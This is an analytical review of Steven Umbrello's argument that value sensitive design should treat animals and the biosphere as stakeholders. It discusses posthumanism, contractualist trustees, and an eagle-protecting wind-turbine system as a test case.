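# Steven Umbrello's case for counting nonhuman stakeholders in value sensitive design

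## Value sensitive design, posthumanism and Umbrello's institute

Value sensitive design (VSD) is a method for building ethical values into technology. In *The Ecological Turn in Design*, the philosopher Steven Umbrello (2021) argued that designers who use VSD are wrong to count only humans as stakeholders, the parties whose interests a design has to take into account. He proposed that designers also consider animals and the wider biosphere for their own sake, with human trustees to speak for them.

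The article, which the journal *Philosophies* published in April 2021, joins two bodies of work that are rarely combined. VSD is a practical procedure that developed among people who study and build computer systems. Umbrello's reasons for changing it come from posthumanism, the philosophical view that humans hold no privileged place among beings. Posthumanism is easy to confuse with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits. The confusion is especially easy in Umbrello's case because he manages an institute that transhumanists set up.

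### How value sensitive design works

VSD is one of several approaches known collectively as design for values. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) lists four claims these approaches share, taken from the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven: technologies can embody values; they have real and sometimes unobvious effects on people, including people who never use them; it matters morally that designers think about those values explicitly; and designers should do so early. They should start early because, although nobody knows much about a new technology's consequences, changing its direction is very expensive or impossible once people depend on it.

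Batya Friedman, of the University of Washington, began developing VSD in the 1990s within human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. She and her colleagues define a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics and morality. They also hold that people shape technologies, which in turn shape how people live.

The method involves three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, which is desk work, the designer lists the groups that a technology could affect, the likely benefits and harms for each, and the values behind them. For example, an invasion of privacy is a harm that involves the value of privacy. The designer then writes a working definition of a few sentences for each important value, often with help from the philosophical literature, and identifies where the groups' values are likely to conflict.

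In the empirical investigation, the designer uses interviews, surveys, observation or drawing exercises to gather evidence of what the people on that map actually value. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking "Why?" more than once. They imagine an older person who dislikes a home video system. When asked why, the person says the family may know that there are visitors, but not who they are. When asked why again, the person mentions a new friend who is none of the family's business. The designer now knows that a system that reports visits without identifying visitors can satisfy both the family's wish for reassurance and the older person's wish for privacy.

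The technical investigation focuses on the technology itself. The designer either examines an existing system to see which values it supports or hinders, or builds a new one to support particular values.

Work on web browsers by Friedman and collaborators shows how the three fit together. On the conceptual side, they held that being informed requires disclosure and comprehension, and that consent requires voluntariness, competence and agreement. On the empirical side, they had users draw a secure web connection. One drawing showed encryption protecting information as it crossed the network. Another showed a box around a safe place on the web, a different idea of security that could lead a person to make different decisions about what to submit. On the technical side, they checked browsers from 1995 to 1999 against their account of consent and found shortcomings in how those browsers handled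 cookies (the small files that websites store on a user's machine). They then built an add-on for the Mozilla browser that let people manage cookies at the moment a site set them.

The investigations repeat, and each can overturn the results of the others. Interviews may reveal a group that the team missed in its desk work, or a value that needs a new definition, and a prototype may expose an unforeseen conflict. Umbrello describes the loop as a series of short trials in which the team tests whether a design meets the values specified for it and, if it does not, goes back to the investigations and changes something. The process can continue after release. The builders of UrbanSim, a simulation for planning land use and transport, kept its software architecture flexible so that they could add environmental and transport indicators as new concerns came up.

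When values conflict, Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat the conflict as a constraint on the design before treating it as a choice between two sides. In one of their techniques, value dams and flows, the designer first discards any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose, then favours the remaining options that many people like. Researchers have used a threshold of roughly 7 to 10% for discarding an option, though Friedman and colleagues call the right figure an open question. Because the technique counts objections, a being that cannot object carries no weight unless somebody objects on its behalf.

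Friedman and David Hendry published a second edition of their book on VSD in 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026) reports on a podcast in which Friedman described engineers who feel paralysed when asked for moral imagination and who say they have little time. She answered with a toolkit they could use quickly and the motto "progress, not perfection". Anyone who wants engineers to consider other species too has to address the same complaint.

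### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Friedman and colleagues call people who interact with a technology its direct stakeholders. Indirect stakeholders rarely or never use the technology, but it affects them. (Umbrello draws the same distinction, but apparently by mistake he cites a pharmacology paper on primates and the side effects of a Parkinson's drug.) In one study, workers in windowless offices watched a live view of a public plaza on a screen. They were the direct stakeholders, and the display may have benefited them physiologically. The people crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders, and the camera put their privacy and security at risk, especially for women. In another project, on a phone app for bus passengers, the analysis identified bus drivers as a key group of indirect stakeholders.

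The categories describe roles, so one person can hold both. A planner who runs UrbanSim to evaluate a new road is a direct stakeholder, and if she lives in the region the road will cross, she is also an indirect one.

Finding the direct stakeholders is usually easy. For the others, Friedman and colleagues suggest that a designer:

1. list as many indirectly affected groups as possible, and define each clearly enough to settle the borderline cases;
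2. give priority to groups that the technology affects strongly, above all where a moral issue arises, and to large groups that it affects somewhat;
3. give a reason for including each group, and also for leaving a group out;
4. check the list against empirical work and revise it.

When people lack the technical, cognitive or physical competence to take part, Friedman and colleagues call for representatives from the affected group or, failing that, advocates. Umbrello's trustees would therefore extend a role that VSD already has.

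Umbrello applies the categories somewhat loosely. He defines direct stakeholders as users, but in his example of lethal autonomous weapons he counts both the soldiers who deploy the weapon and the enemy combatants, who do not use it. This does little harm to his argument, since animals would almost always be indirect stakeholders. A more serious difficulty is ranking indirect stakeholders and justifying the exclusion of some, which Friedman and colleagues themselves name among the areas where VSD most needs new methods. Including every affected species would lengthen a list that is already hard to cut.

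VSD's stakeholders in the 2017 survey are broadly all human: individuals, groups, organisations, institutions and societies. Friedman's group lists environmental sustainability among the values that computer systems often affect, but defines it as keeping ecosystems able to meet present needs without compromising future generations. Umbrello takes this to mean human needs and human generations, which is surely right given how the group defines a value. On that reading, a wetland matters for what people get out of it.

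As a description of VSD in general, though, his claim is too sweeping. A University of Washington teaching text on UW Pressbooks says that stakeholders can include nonhuman living things with moral standing, such as salmon, killer whales, rivers and ecosystems. It adds that historic buildings or sacred mountain tops might also count in some projects. The method's home university therefore already accepts nonhuman stakeholders, at least partly, and Umbrello's complaint is less interesting than his reasons for including them and his account of which ones should count.

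### What to do about human limits

Those reasons are posthumanist. Posthumanism and transhumanism both took shape around the late 1980s and early 1990s, and adherents of both see the human condition as changeable. The philosopher Francesca Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, blames much of the confusion between them on the word "posthuman". Some transhumanists use it for a future descendant of ours whom technology has changed so radically that "human" no longer fits. Posthumanists use it for a different way of understanding existing humans.

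Transhumanists and posthumanists differ most clearly over human limits such as ageing, death, weak memory and faulty reasoning. The Transhumanist Declaration of 1998 lists ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth as limits to overcome. Transhumanists want to push back human limits by means ranging from regenerative medicine to radical life extension, mind uploading and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Posthumanists want to correct the belief that humans are separate from other beings and above them, and do not regard mortality or a finite mind as a defect.

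Umbrello writes that transhumanism "conceptualises human limits as a resource", by which he seems to mean raw material for enhancement. Posthumanists answer that people need not become functionally immortal to carry on, and that nobody has to use technology to create the posthuman, because "Humans were always already posthuman." Humans evolved from the same material as every other organism and have always depended on other living things. On this view, the separate and superior "human" of the humanist tradition never existed, and people need only recognise that. Umbrello takes much of this from the Italian philosopher Leonardo Caffo.

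The difference matters a great deal to a designer, because a transhumanist will ask what a new device can do for human bodies and minds, while a posthumanist will ask which nonhumans it will affect.

Ferrando calls transhumanism an "ultra-humanism" because its adherents keep the Enlightenment's trust in reason and progress and still put the human at the centre. She argues that the hierarchy that placed humans above animals also served to place some humans above others, as when slaveholders treated enslaved people as property and when women, among others, were left at the margins of what counted as human. Posthumanists reject the whole hierarchy, including speciesism (giving a being less moral consideration because of its species), and they do not want to put machines at the top instead.

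Ferrando favours posthumanism, which she presents as more comprehensive than transhumanism. Her description of transhumanism as human-centred fits its enhancement programme better than it fits some transhumanists, and it does not easily fit Umbrello's own institute.

### The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) is a small American nonprofit think tank. According to its profile on Idealist, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded it in 2004. Hughes, its executive director, said in a statement by IEET (2016) that the founders wanted a left-of-centre policy group to work in tandem with the World Transhumanist Association. They left "transhumanism" out of the name so that other intellectuals could take part without the movement's stigma and factional politics. According to the Journal of Ethics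 and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce started the institute's journal in 1998 as *The Journal of Transhumanism*, and IEET took it over and renamed it in November 2004. IEET now calls its outlook "technoprogressive", meaning that it believes technology can make people freer and happier so long as it is safe and everyone has fair access to it. It remains particularly interested in human enhancement.

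Umbrello became managing director in April 2016, according to his *Curriculum vitae* (2019). He still holds the post and is also a research fellow at the University of Turin, according to *Steven Umbrello*, a profile from 4TU, a group of Dutch technical universities. The profile also lists more recent work that applies the ideas of the Catholic theologian Bernard Lonergan to AI.

Five years before Umbrello became managing director, the institute announced a programme called Rights of Non-Human Persons, under the Canadian futurist George Dvorsky, to win human-level rights for certain species (IEET, 2011). The programme covered great apes, whales and dolphins, elephants and parrots, which it said show traits of a person such as self-awareness, intentionality, creativity and symbolic communication. The institute held a conference on nonhuman rights at Yale in 2013. In 2016 Hughes proposed shifting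 the institute's focus from this and its other separate programmes to promoting technoprogressive politics.

IEET described the programme as non-anthropocentric, and it was in the sense that being human no longer decided who counted as a person. But the programme still ranked beings, and some animal-rights advocates objected that it merely replaced one hierarchy with another. IEET largely accepted this description. It said rights would have to be extended step by step and that this would "have to involve a hierarchical approach", because animals differ in their capacity to suffer and in their cognitive and emotional sophistication. It saw personhood as a spectrum and expected to recognise more kinds of being as persons over time, possibly including advanced artificial intelligence. It also argued that the approach was practical because other strategies had won animals almost no meaningful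 legal protection.

Posthumanism differs from the personhood programme in removing the ranking of beings altogether. Umbrello mentions clay roof tiles that let city birds nest safely. Under the personhood programme, a designer choosing tiles would need to know how much mental life a sparrow has. Parrots were on the first list and sparrows were not, so a sparrow could be given some protection as a creature able to suffer, but not yet the rights of a person. A river could never qualify because it has no mind. On the posthumanist view, neither the sparrow nor the river has to qualify, because no kind of being ranks above another. Designers can use a ranking to decide whom to favour when interests clash, however, and those who give it up have to find that guidance elsewhere.

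Umbrello's comments on transhumanism in the article are mostly hostile, contrary to what his job might suggest, and he does not cite the personhood programme. "The will towards progress and human betterment has infected the discourse," he complains of transhumanist talk about hybrids. When he dismisses the idea of a technical fix, he cites a history of transhumanist thought by Bostrom, one of his institute's founders, that appeared in the institute's journal. Three months after the article came out, he discussed both transhumanism and VSD with the podcaster Ben Byford on *Value Sensitive Design with Steven Umbrello* (2021).

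Umbrello adapted the article from *Safe-(For Who?)-By-Design* (2018), the research paper he wrote under Daniel McArthur's supervision for his master's degree in science and technology studies at York University in Toronto. The two abstracts match almost sentence for sentence, except that the article replaces "safe-by-design" with "design for values", a term he had treated as interchangeable with it in 2018. In the York paper's acknowledgements, he thanks the department for welcoming him despite his analytic background and for introducing him to "novel and strange ideas". This partly explains why an article on engineering method spends its longest section on continental philosophy. In the published article's acknowledgements, he states that its views are not necessarily those of IEET.

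## Deciding which beings count as stakeholders

Umbrello's reasons for including nonhuman beings amount to a case against anthropocentrism, the view that humans are the centre of value and that other beings matter only through their use to humans. Umbrello does not lay the case out formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. The values that VSD's founders list are human values. Even environmental sustainability is about ecosystems meeting the needs of present and future people.
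2. A designer who works from that list will consider animals and ecosystems only so far as people need them.
3. People have justified this privilege with beliefs about ethics, the universe and the origin of life, and those beliefs are false.
4. Without them, no kind of being ranks above another.
5. Designers should therefore consider nonhuman beings for their own sake.

But human values need not be about humans, since people can find things other than themselves important. Someone who wants wolves to survive in a forest she will never visit has a human value that is about wolves. Umbrello is therefore wrong to infer that the listed values "must primarily serve human needs" because they are human. He has found a fault in the list more than in the method. His case therefore depends mostly on his claim that human privilege is based on false beliefs, for which he relies on Leonardo Caffo.

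### Three supports from Caffo

Umbrello worked from Caffo's 2017 Italian book and later translated it into English. In *The Contemporary Posthuman*, Caffo (2022) describes anthropocentrism as resting on three "axes", in ethics, metaphysics and science.

The ethical axis is speciesism. Caffo borrows an argument from the philosopher Peter Singer. A speciesist reasons that if X does not belong to the same species as Y, nobody owes X the same moral treatment. Replace "species" with "sex" and the same reasoning justifies sexism, so anyone who rejects it there should reject it here. Caffo adds that speciesism survives partly through concealment, since animal remains go into camera film, glue and sweets without consumers noticing. (He also says that Americans kill fifty billion large mammals a year for food. That cannot be right, as it would come to about 150 for every resident, but the argument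 does not depend on it.)

On the metaphysical axis, Caffo and Umbrello start from astronomy. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and Copernicus made it one planet among others. Umbrello holds that people should now give up the belief in a human centre that came with the old astronomy. He objects on similar grounds to Immanuel Kant's view that people can know things only as they appear to human minds. He sides with the speculative realists, a group of recent philosophers who reply that objects also relate to one another with no human involved. He ends up with a flat ontology, an account of what exists that ranks no kind of being above another.

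The scientific axis runs from creationism to Darwin. In Genesis, God gives humans dominion over the fish, the birds and the cattle. Darwin explained humans and all other organisms by the same undirected process, which leaves no special substance, such as a soul, to set humans above the rest.

Umbrello derives what he calls a body-oriented ethics from these three supports. Under this ethics, one being may not cross the limits or violate the rights of another's body without consent, unless it must, as in self-preservation. He had reached the same rule by the same route, and partly in the same words, three years earlier in a short paper, *Posthumanism* (Umbrello, 2018). There he complained that posthumanist writing relied too much on metaphor and lacked "clear and actionable ethics".

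The body-oriented rule probably does not fill that gap. A bat cannot consent to a wind turbine, so the rule's result depends entirely on which rights the bat's body has and what counts as necessary, and Umbrello specifies neither. He also likens the rule to Singer's philosophy, but Singer is a utilitarian who weighs interests against each other and treats no body as inviolable. Utilitarianism is also one of the theories Umbrello wants designers to abandon.

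### How well the supports hold

The argument from speciesism is the best of the three, and it does not depend on astronomy or ontology. It shows that species alone is a poor reason for ignoring a being, but the differences that tend to go with species may still matter. Men and women can both suffer and make plans for next year. A hen can suffer but probably makes no such plans, and an oak, as far as anyone knows, does neither.

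The Copernican argument is weak. The Earth's position has no bearing on whose suffering matters, and many people who know that the Earth orbits the Sun still put humans first. Umbrello partly concedes this in a footnote, where he grants that the reasoning "borders on committing the genetic fallacy", the mistake of judging a belief by its origin. He replies that the old beliefs are also false on their own grounds, but that applies to the astronomy. To undermine the moral belief as well, he would have to show that it never had any other support. People have also defended human priority by pointing to human reason, to the special duties people have to one another, and to the richer lives that humans may be able to lead. These defences may be bad, but they don't depend on the Earth being at the centre of the universe.

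Darwin's theory is a stronger argument against putting humans first, but it applies to fewer versions of that view. Anyone who puts humans first because God gave them souls and dominion loses that support if the creation story is false. Common descent also makes it more likely that other animals feel pain much as humans do. But humans share ancestry with bacteria too, and nobody infers from this that bacteria feel anything.

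Belief in creation doesn't have to lead to contempt for animals either. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) mention the biologist E. O. Wilson, who urged fundamentalist Christians and evolutionary biologists to protect biodiversity together, the Christians because God had made them stewards of his creatures and the biologists because life on Earth depends on it. Friedman and Hendry conclude that designers can often get stakeholders to agree on an action even when they disagree about the reasons for it. A team loses that advantage if its members must first accept posthumanism.

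Even if Umbrello has established his flat ontology, it is a claim about what exists, and it does not tell anyone how to treat anything. Friedman and Hendry make the general point that facts do not logically entail values. In *Posthumanism and Design*, a survey of posthumanist ideas for designers, Forlano (2017) quotes the writer Ian Bogost, who holds that plumbers, cotton, bonobos, DVD players and sandstone all exist equally. If existing equally meant counting equally, a designer would owe the DVD player as much as the bonobo. If it does not, the designer needs some other reason to consider the bonobo, and that reason would be enough without the ontology.

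A flat ontology can still usefully remove one defence of human priority, the idea that humans have a higher kind of being. That shifts the burden of proof onto people who hold that idea. But even Caffo distinguishes humans from other beings. He writes that humans are not superior but do have a specific responsibility, and people don't expect bonobos to bear the same responsibility.

### Animals, living things, the biosphere or objects

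Umbrello never settles which beings deserve consideration, because he never settles what earns it. In his abstract, the missing stakeholders are nonhuman animals. In the philosophical sections, they are all forms of life. His practical proposal is for specialists to represent the interests of the biosphere. He also writes about "objects", which he defines in a footnote as any entity or event. Forlano reports Bogost's view that posthumanists have not gone far enough in criticising anthropocentrism, and a flat ontology does seem to offer no good reason to exclude even a DVD player.

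The ambiguity would be harmless if what is good for the biosphere were always good for the animals in it. Often it is not. Imagine a team designing an automatic trap to kill rats on an island where they eat the chicks of a rare seabird:

- If the stakeholders are individual animals, the rats have the most to lose, and the team has to weigh their deaths against those of the chicks.
- If the stakeholder is the island's ecosystem, the trap is probably a benefit, and the rats are the problem it solves.
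- If the team follows the body-oriented rule, it seems to have to stop work, because the trap destroys the rats' bodies without consent and no designer's survival depends on it.

Two specialists, one representing the biosphere and one representing the rats, would give the team opposite advice, and Umbrello's argument supports both.

Umbrello acknowledges that some beings have to lose. Researchers who look for a cure for Zika favour humans over the virus, and he comments, "Here, perhaps we should." Similarly, a designer who makes room for sheep will exclude foxes and the diseases that kill sheep. Umbrello calls these choices "biocentric", which is odd because Friedman and Hendry use that word in its usual sense, for valuing all living things in and of themselves. Someone who does that still needs a reason to prefer the sheep to the fox. The exception for self-preservation would cover Zika,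 but it would cover the foxes only if the shepherd were starving.

### Earlier work on nonhuman stakeholders

Like the University of Washington's teaching text, Friedman and Hendry contradict Umbrello's claim that all stakeholders are human. Two years before he published that claim, they wrote that stakeholders can include nonhuman species, as well as past and future generations. In one of their examples, game wardens track snow leopards by GPS collar to protect them from poachers. The wardens and the leopards, which wear the collars, are direct stakeholders, and the poachers are indirect ones.

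Friedman and Hendry also have a short passage headed "Beyond human values", which names other species, superorganisms, the Earth and social robots as nonhuman entities that technologies may affect. They expect designers to need both human-centred and biocentric reasons for considering these entities, and they say that how to account for the entities' values is an open question. They return to the question at the end of the book and ask how pets, wild animals, oceans and ecosystems might gain standing in a design project.

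Umbrello does not cite the book, most likely because of timing. He adapted the article from his master's dissertation at York University, and several of the article's web references still have access dates from June 2018.

Umbrello's claim about practice is better supported. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021), in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, report on a week-long workshop in Leiden where 41 researchers chose the field's main problems for the next decade. Friedman and Hendry had included nonhuman stakeholders in their own list of fifteen challenges in 2015. The topic is not among the workshop's eight, though Friedman and colleagues add that neither list is exhaustive. So the founders had named the problem at least six years before Umbrello's article, but the wider group had not made it a priority. Even the 2019 book offers questions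 about nonhuman stakeholders rather than a method for including them.

Umbrello also claims that, to the best of his knowledge, his is the "first concerted paper" that both assesses design for values mainly through ecological writing from science and technology studies and works out how animals could enter the value stage of VSD. This narrow claim may well be true. It would be false of posthumanism and design in general, as shown by Forlano's survey, which Umbrello does not cite either.

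Forlano suggests that designers begin a project by asking who or what the users are, human or nonhuman, and for whom or what the design should be desirable. She also asks what designers would need to know to find out what chickens want. Her example is the American producer Perdue, which raises 640 million birds a year. After an animal rights group documented appalling conditions at a chicken farm, the company worked with a veterinarian and graduate students to study what makes chickens active, happy and healthy. It then began adding windows, play structures and more varied feed, and fewer birds died. Forlano cannot tell whether the motive was concern or public relations, but the chickens benefited either way. They were still a product, though, and a team that counted them as stakeholders for their own sake would have had to ask whether to build the farm at all.

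Her other case is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which gained the legal rights of a person in 2017 after a Māori tribe had argued for 140 years that it was a living entity. The tribe regards the river as an ancestor, so its standing rests on kinship and doesn't depend on a flat ontology or on whether the river can feel.

### Starting from interests instead

In 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Connecting the dots* (2026), the philosopher Eline de Jong sets out a simpler way to bring animals into VSD. She suggests that the values in VSD trace back to morally relevant interests, meaning interests that people have moral reasons to take into account. A sentient animal, one that can feel pleasure or pain, has at least an interest in not suffering. What people build can harm that interest, so they owe the animal consideration.

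This argument requires only that animals matter somewhat and for their own sake, so a designer can accept it while believing that humans matter more. It does not depend on Copernicus or Kant. VSD also needs little change, since designers who use it already look for everyone a technology is likely to affect. De Jong wants them to include affected animals by default, so that a team has to defend leaving one out.

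She argues that designers now mostly treat animals as resources, as in farm systems whose makers maximise output within minimal welfare rules. Taking animals' interests seriously from the start would change many technologies, and some might never be built.

Caffo is closer to this position than Umbrello's article suggests. He calls his view "weak" antispeciesism, meaning that defenders of animals should play down arguments from ecology, politics or health and rely on the animals' pain. Umbrello takes "weak" to mean respecting the differences between beings, and leaves out Caffo's emphasis on pain.

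The approaches include different things:

| | Flat ontology, if existing equally meant counting equally | Body-oriented ethics | Interests, with sentience as the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Bee | Counts | Counts | Depends on whether bees can feel |
| Oak | Counts | Counts, if any living body does | Only through the animals and people it affects |
| River or ecosystem | Counts | Unclear, since it has no obvious body | Only through the animals and people it affects |
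| DVD player | Counts | Presumably does not count | Does not count |

The main weakness of the interest-based approach is its treatment of rivers and ecosystems. If the rare seabird on the island dies out, a designer who looks only at interests can count the suffering of the last birds and the loss to people and other animals, but not the loss of the species in itself. Many conservationists would find that inadequate. Umbrello's conclusion does cover the species and the island, but he doesn't explain what makes things go well or badly for an ecosystem that feels nothing. Anyone who wants designers to protect ecosystems for their own sake needs a separate argument, whether from biocentric ethics or from a relationship like the one between the tribe and the Whanganui.

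De Jong acknowledges that interests leave some questions about animals unsettled too. She calls sentience a relatively uncontroversial threshold, which is fair for pigs but less so for insects. A design team still has to determine, case by case, which sentient animals a technology affects, then weigh them against people and against one another. She doesn't expect to learn soon whether a chimpanzee's well-being counts the same as a chicken's.

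To give VSD a clearer aim, De Jong would combine it with the capabilities approach, in which people judge well-being by what an individual is actually able to do and be. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has listed such capabilities for animals. A designer could use her list to ask both whether a barn hurts a hen and whether it lets the hen live as hens do. The designer would still be guessing to some extent, because the hen cannot correct the answer. In that case, De Jong advises erring on the side of protecting the animal and using what people know about human capabilities as a stand-in, though this knowledge may not be a very good guide for a hen.

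## Representing nonhuman beings in a design process

Animals can't attend design meetings, so a designer who accepts that they count needs another way to represent their interests. Umbrello suggests a shared forum, six guidelines and a new role on the design team, the trustee.

Umbrello calls the forum a "third space" between peoples, human and nonhuman. The dialogue there about the design must be explicit, public and accessible to all interested or relevant stakeholders. He does not say who convenes the forum or how its participants reach a decision.

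The guidelines are meant as starting premises for every kind of design for values. In plainer words than his, they are:

1. Give up "moral law theories" and adopt an embodied ethics that helps people understand and respect other beings.
2. Put no species at the centre, and share space and agency among all of them.
3. Recognise that beings are connected to one another but remain distinct.
4. Imagine as many futures as possible without letting anyone impose one, and let only embodied ethics limit the choice.
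5. Design collectively, and reject domination and hierarchy.
6. Remember that earlier projects still shape what people can build now and later.

(The published version of the sixth begins "Past papers must be understood as symbiotic", which makes little sense. A reviewer had complained that Umbrello called his article a project, and Umbrello replied that he had corrected the word to "paper" throughout. He probably changed this one by accident.)

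The guidelines describe an attitude more than a procedure, and a team could adopt all six and still not know whether to build anything. The fifth is hard to follow, because a design that spares one species to the detriment of another ranks the two, at least for that purpose. Umbrello expects the objection that his premises are hard to put into practice. He answers that a clear set of design rules would belong to analytic philosophy, whose axioms posthumanists do not accept. He concedes that designers need a starting point, and turns to trustees to provide one.

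### The contractualist argument for trustees

The idea of a trustee comes from contractualism, the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this theory, an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. An eagle cannot consider or reject principles, so the theory looks unpromising for animals. The philosopher Peter Carruthers concludes that animals lack moral standing. As Umbrello presents Carruthers's argument, morality is an agreement among rational agents, and animals do not reason well enough to make agreements with people or with one another.

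Contractualists give full moral status to infants and people with severe cognitive impairments, even though they, like animals, cannot make agreements. A rational adult, the trustee, speaks for them. Umbrello infers that this status cannot depend on the ability to reason. Infants do belong to the same species as the adults who make the agreement, but he has already rejected species as a reason for granting moral status, so he sees no reason why a trustee could not also represent an animal.

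Contractualists answer that leaving out infants and impaired adults would offend people's intuitions so badly that society would become unstable. Umbrello accepts this as far as it goes. If that is the reason for including them, infants have their status because other people care what happens to them, and their species matters only indirectly. In a footnote, Umbrello replies by imagining a state that orders the killing of all pets, and suggests that people's bonds with their animals could destabilise society in a similar way.

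That is plausible, but it helps his case only a little. Dog owners might riot for their dogs, but hardly anyone would riot for a rat, so the reply protects animals in proportion to human affection. It also protects them for the sake of public order, which is the kind of human-centred reason Umbrello wants designers to give up.

He would have done better to attack the stability argument itself. An orphan surely still counts even if nobody loves her and her death would cause no unrest. A contractualist could say that a rule covering every human is safer than a rule with exceptions, but that makes the orphan's status a matter of convenience. It seems more likely that she counts because things can go badly for her, as they can for a rat.

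Scanlon is less hostile to the idea than Carruthers. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, the book from which Umbrello takes the theory, Scanlon discusses trustees for animals as one way to make sense of the thought that a person can wrong an animal, but he does not claim that every contractualist has to accept this approach.

### A theory that the first guideline forbids

Umbrello uses "moral law theories" to mean utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) and their offshoots. Philosophers usually count contractualism as an offshoot of deontology, and Scanlon's definition of wrongness refers to principles for the general regulation of behaviour. A designer who follows the first guideline therefore seems to have to reject contractualism, the theory that the trustees come from.

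Umbrello tries to avoid this problem by calling contractualism a "preliminary, ad hoc heuristic" that analytically minded designers can use until they have changed their outlook. He also wants to remove its anthropocentrism and its emphasis on reason. It is unclear how much of contractualism would remain, since its whole test is what someone could *reasonably* reject.

The journal published its peer reviews with the article, and they show that the reviewers noticed the problem. One reviewer of the first submission could not tell whether Umbrello wanted to accept a modified contractualism or reject it, and remarked that a page or two was unnecessary if he rejected it. Umbrello replied that he had clarified the point. When he resubmitted, a reviewer found that he said many things but formulated no theory. Umbrello again replied that he had clarified what he was doing, and the reviewer raised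 no further concerns.

The same reviewer objected that moral theory has ancient roots, in virtue ethics for example, and did not begin after the Enlightenment. Umbrello replied that virtue ethics is not a moral law theory and added a footnote saying so. This answers the historical objection, but he still misclassifies contractualism.

Another reviewer, writing from the perspective of design practice, asked for more examples of technical design. Umbrello did not clearly reply to that request, but he said he intended to write another paper for designers and invited the reviewer to collaborate on it. The published article gives one clause each to bird-friendly roof tiles, the air in aeroplane cabins, and wireless devices that Umbrello says disorient bees.

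The trustee role can be defended despite these objections because it doesn't depend on contractualism. VSD already provides advocates for people who cannot take part, and Eline de Jong's argument from animals' interests gives a simpler reason to extend that practice to animals.

### Wind turbines that stop for eagles

Umbrello does not apply his method to any technology from start to finish. A camera system that stops wind turbines when eagles approach would be a good test of the method because biologists have counted the dead birds. The example is not his, and the system's makers did not set out to test his ideas.

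The system is called IdentiFlight. *Eagles enter rotor-swept zones of wind turbines at rates that vary* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works at Top of the World, a 110-turbine wind farm in Wyoming. Each unit has eight fixed cameras that pick up moving objects and a steerable one that photographs them ten times a second. AI software classifies each object as an eagle or something else. If it classifies an object as an eagle with at least 90% confidence, it stops a turbine whenever the bird comes within 150 metres. Between 150 and 350 metres, it stops the turbine only if the bird is on course to reach the blades within a set number of seconds.

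The wind farm's operators are direct stakeholders. Eagles are indirect stakeholders under Umbrello's definition, though Friedman and Hendry might disagree, since they count snow leopards in GPS collars as direct stakeholders. Other indirect stakeholders include the households that buy the power, other birds and bats that fly among the turbines, the animals that eagles eat, and any creature harmed by climate change if fossil fuels replace the lost wind power.

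A raptor biologist would be the obvious choice of trustee for the eagles. In the conceptual investigation, she would identify their interests, which are presumably to stay alive and to keep hunting and nesting in the area. She can use flight tracks, nest surveys and carcasses as evidence in place of interviews.

As a design requirement, she might ask that the blades be slow enough to be harmless by the time an eagle reaches them. At Top of the World, she would have objected to the warning time, which fell from 30 seconds to 10 in August 2018 and rose to only 15 in September 2019, according to McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2022) in *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment*. The turbines there need at least 20 seconds to stop, according to Duerr, Parsons and colleagues (2023) in *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines*.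 An eagle flying straight in could therefore arrive before the blades had stopped, although slower blades may be less dangerous.

She would also want to know which mistakes the software makes. Duerr and colleagues ran IdentiFlight for a year at the Manzana wind farm in California, whose owner funded the trial, and had biologists check the software's identifications. Partway through, the software gained a neural network meant to stop it from mistaking ravens for eagles. By their counts, overall accuracy rose from 85% to 94%, but the share of eagle records the software missed rose from 9% to 31%. Most of the records were not of eagles, so the software could get much worse at recognising eagles while its overall score improved. A trustee for the eagles would have a reason to look further into a change that an engineer might well report as progress.

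**Lost electricity.** The Manzana trial logged the stops the system would have ordered on 21 turbines, without stopping them. The system would have ordered 850 stops for eagles, totaling 53.6 hours, and 5,439 for things the software mistook for eagles, totaling 301.3 hours. Together, these stops would have taken up about 0.2% of the turbines' hours in a year.

The loss is greater at Cattle Hill, a Tasmanian wind farm with the same system. Its operator, Goldwind, puts the loss at about 1% of generation, according to RenewEconomy's *Wind farm bird protection continues to cut eagle deaths*. Another RenewEconomy report gives about 14.5 hours of stoppages a day across 48 turbines, or 1.3% of turbine hours. The farm generates enough power for about 16,765 homes, according to Gifford (2025), in *Annual Environmental Review 2025*, so a 1% loss equals the power for roughly 170 homes.

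Designers may be able to reduce the loss while still protecting the eagles. McClure and colleagues found that only 29.5% of eagle approaches within 150 metres of a turbine at Top of the World ended in the space the blades sweep. The figure ranged from 19% at the safest turbine to 45% at the riskiest, but every turbine had the same stopping rule. A stricter rule at the riskier turbines and a looser one at the safer ones might suit both the eagles and the operator.

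The first result came from McClure, Roleck and colleagues (2021), who compared Top of the World with a wind farm 15 km away that lacked the system in *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines*. Eagle deaths rose by 113% at the other site and fell by 63% at Top of the World. If deaths there would otherwise have risen by as much, the system reduced them by 82%, with a margin of error from 75% to 89%.

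Huso and Dalthorp disputed this in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate* (2023). They objected that the comparison set a four-year average against a single year, at a single site, and assumed that the change at the neighbouring farm would have repeated itself exactly. They also asked why 7 of 42 reported deaths were missing from the data. They estimated a 50% reduction, with a range from an 89% reduction to a 159% increase, so by their figures the system might not have reduced deaths at all. McClure and his co-authors replied in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations, and disregards realities* (2023) that searchers had found the missing carcasses by chance or outside the search areas, and that Huso and Dalthorp had ignored the comparison site.

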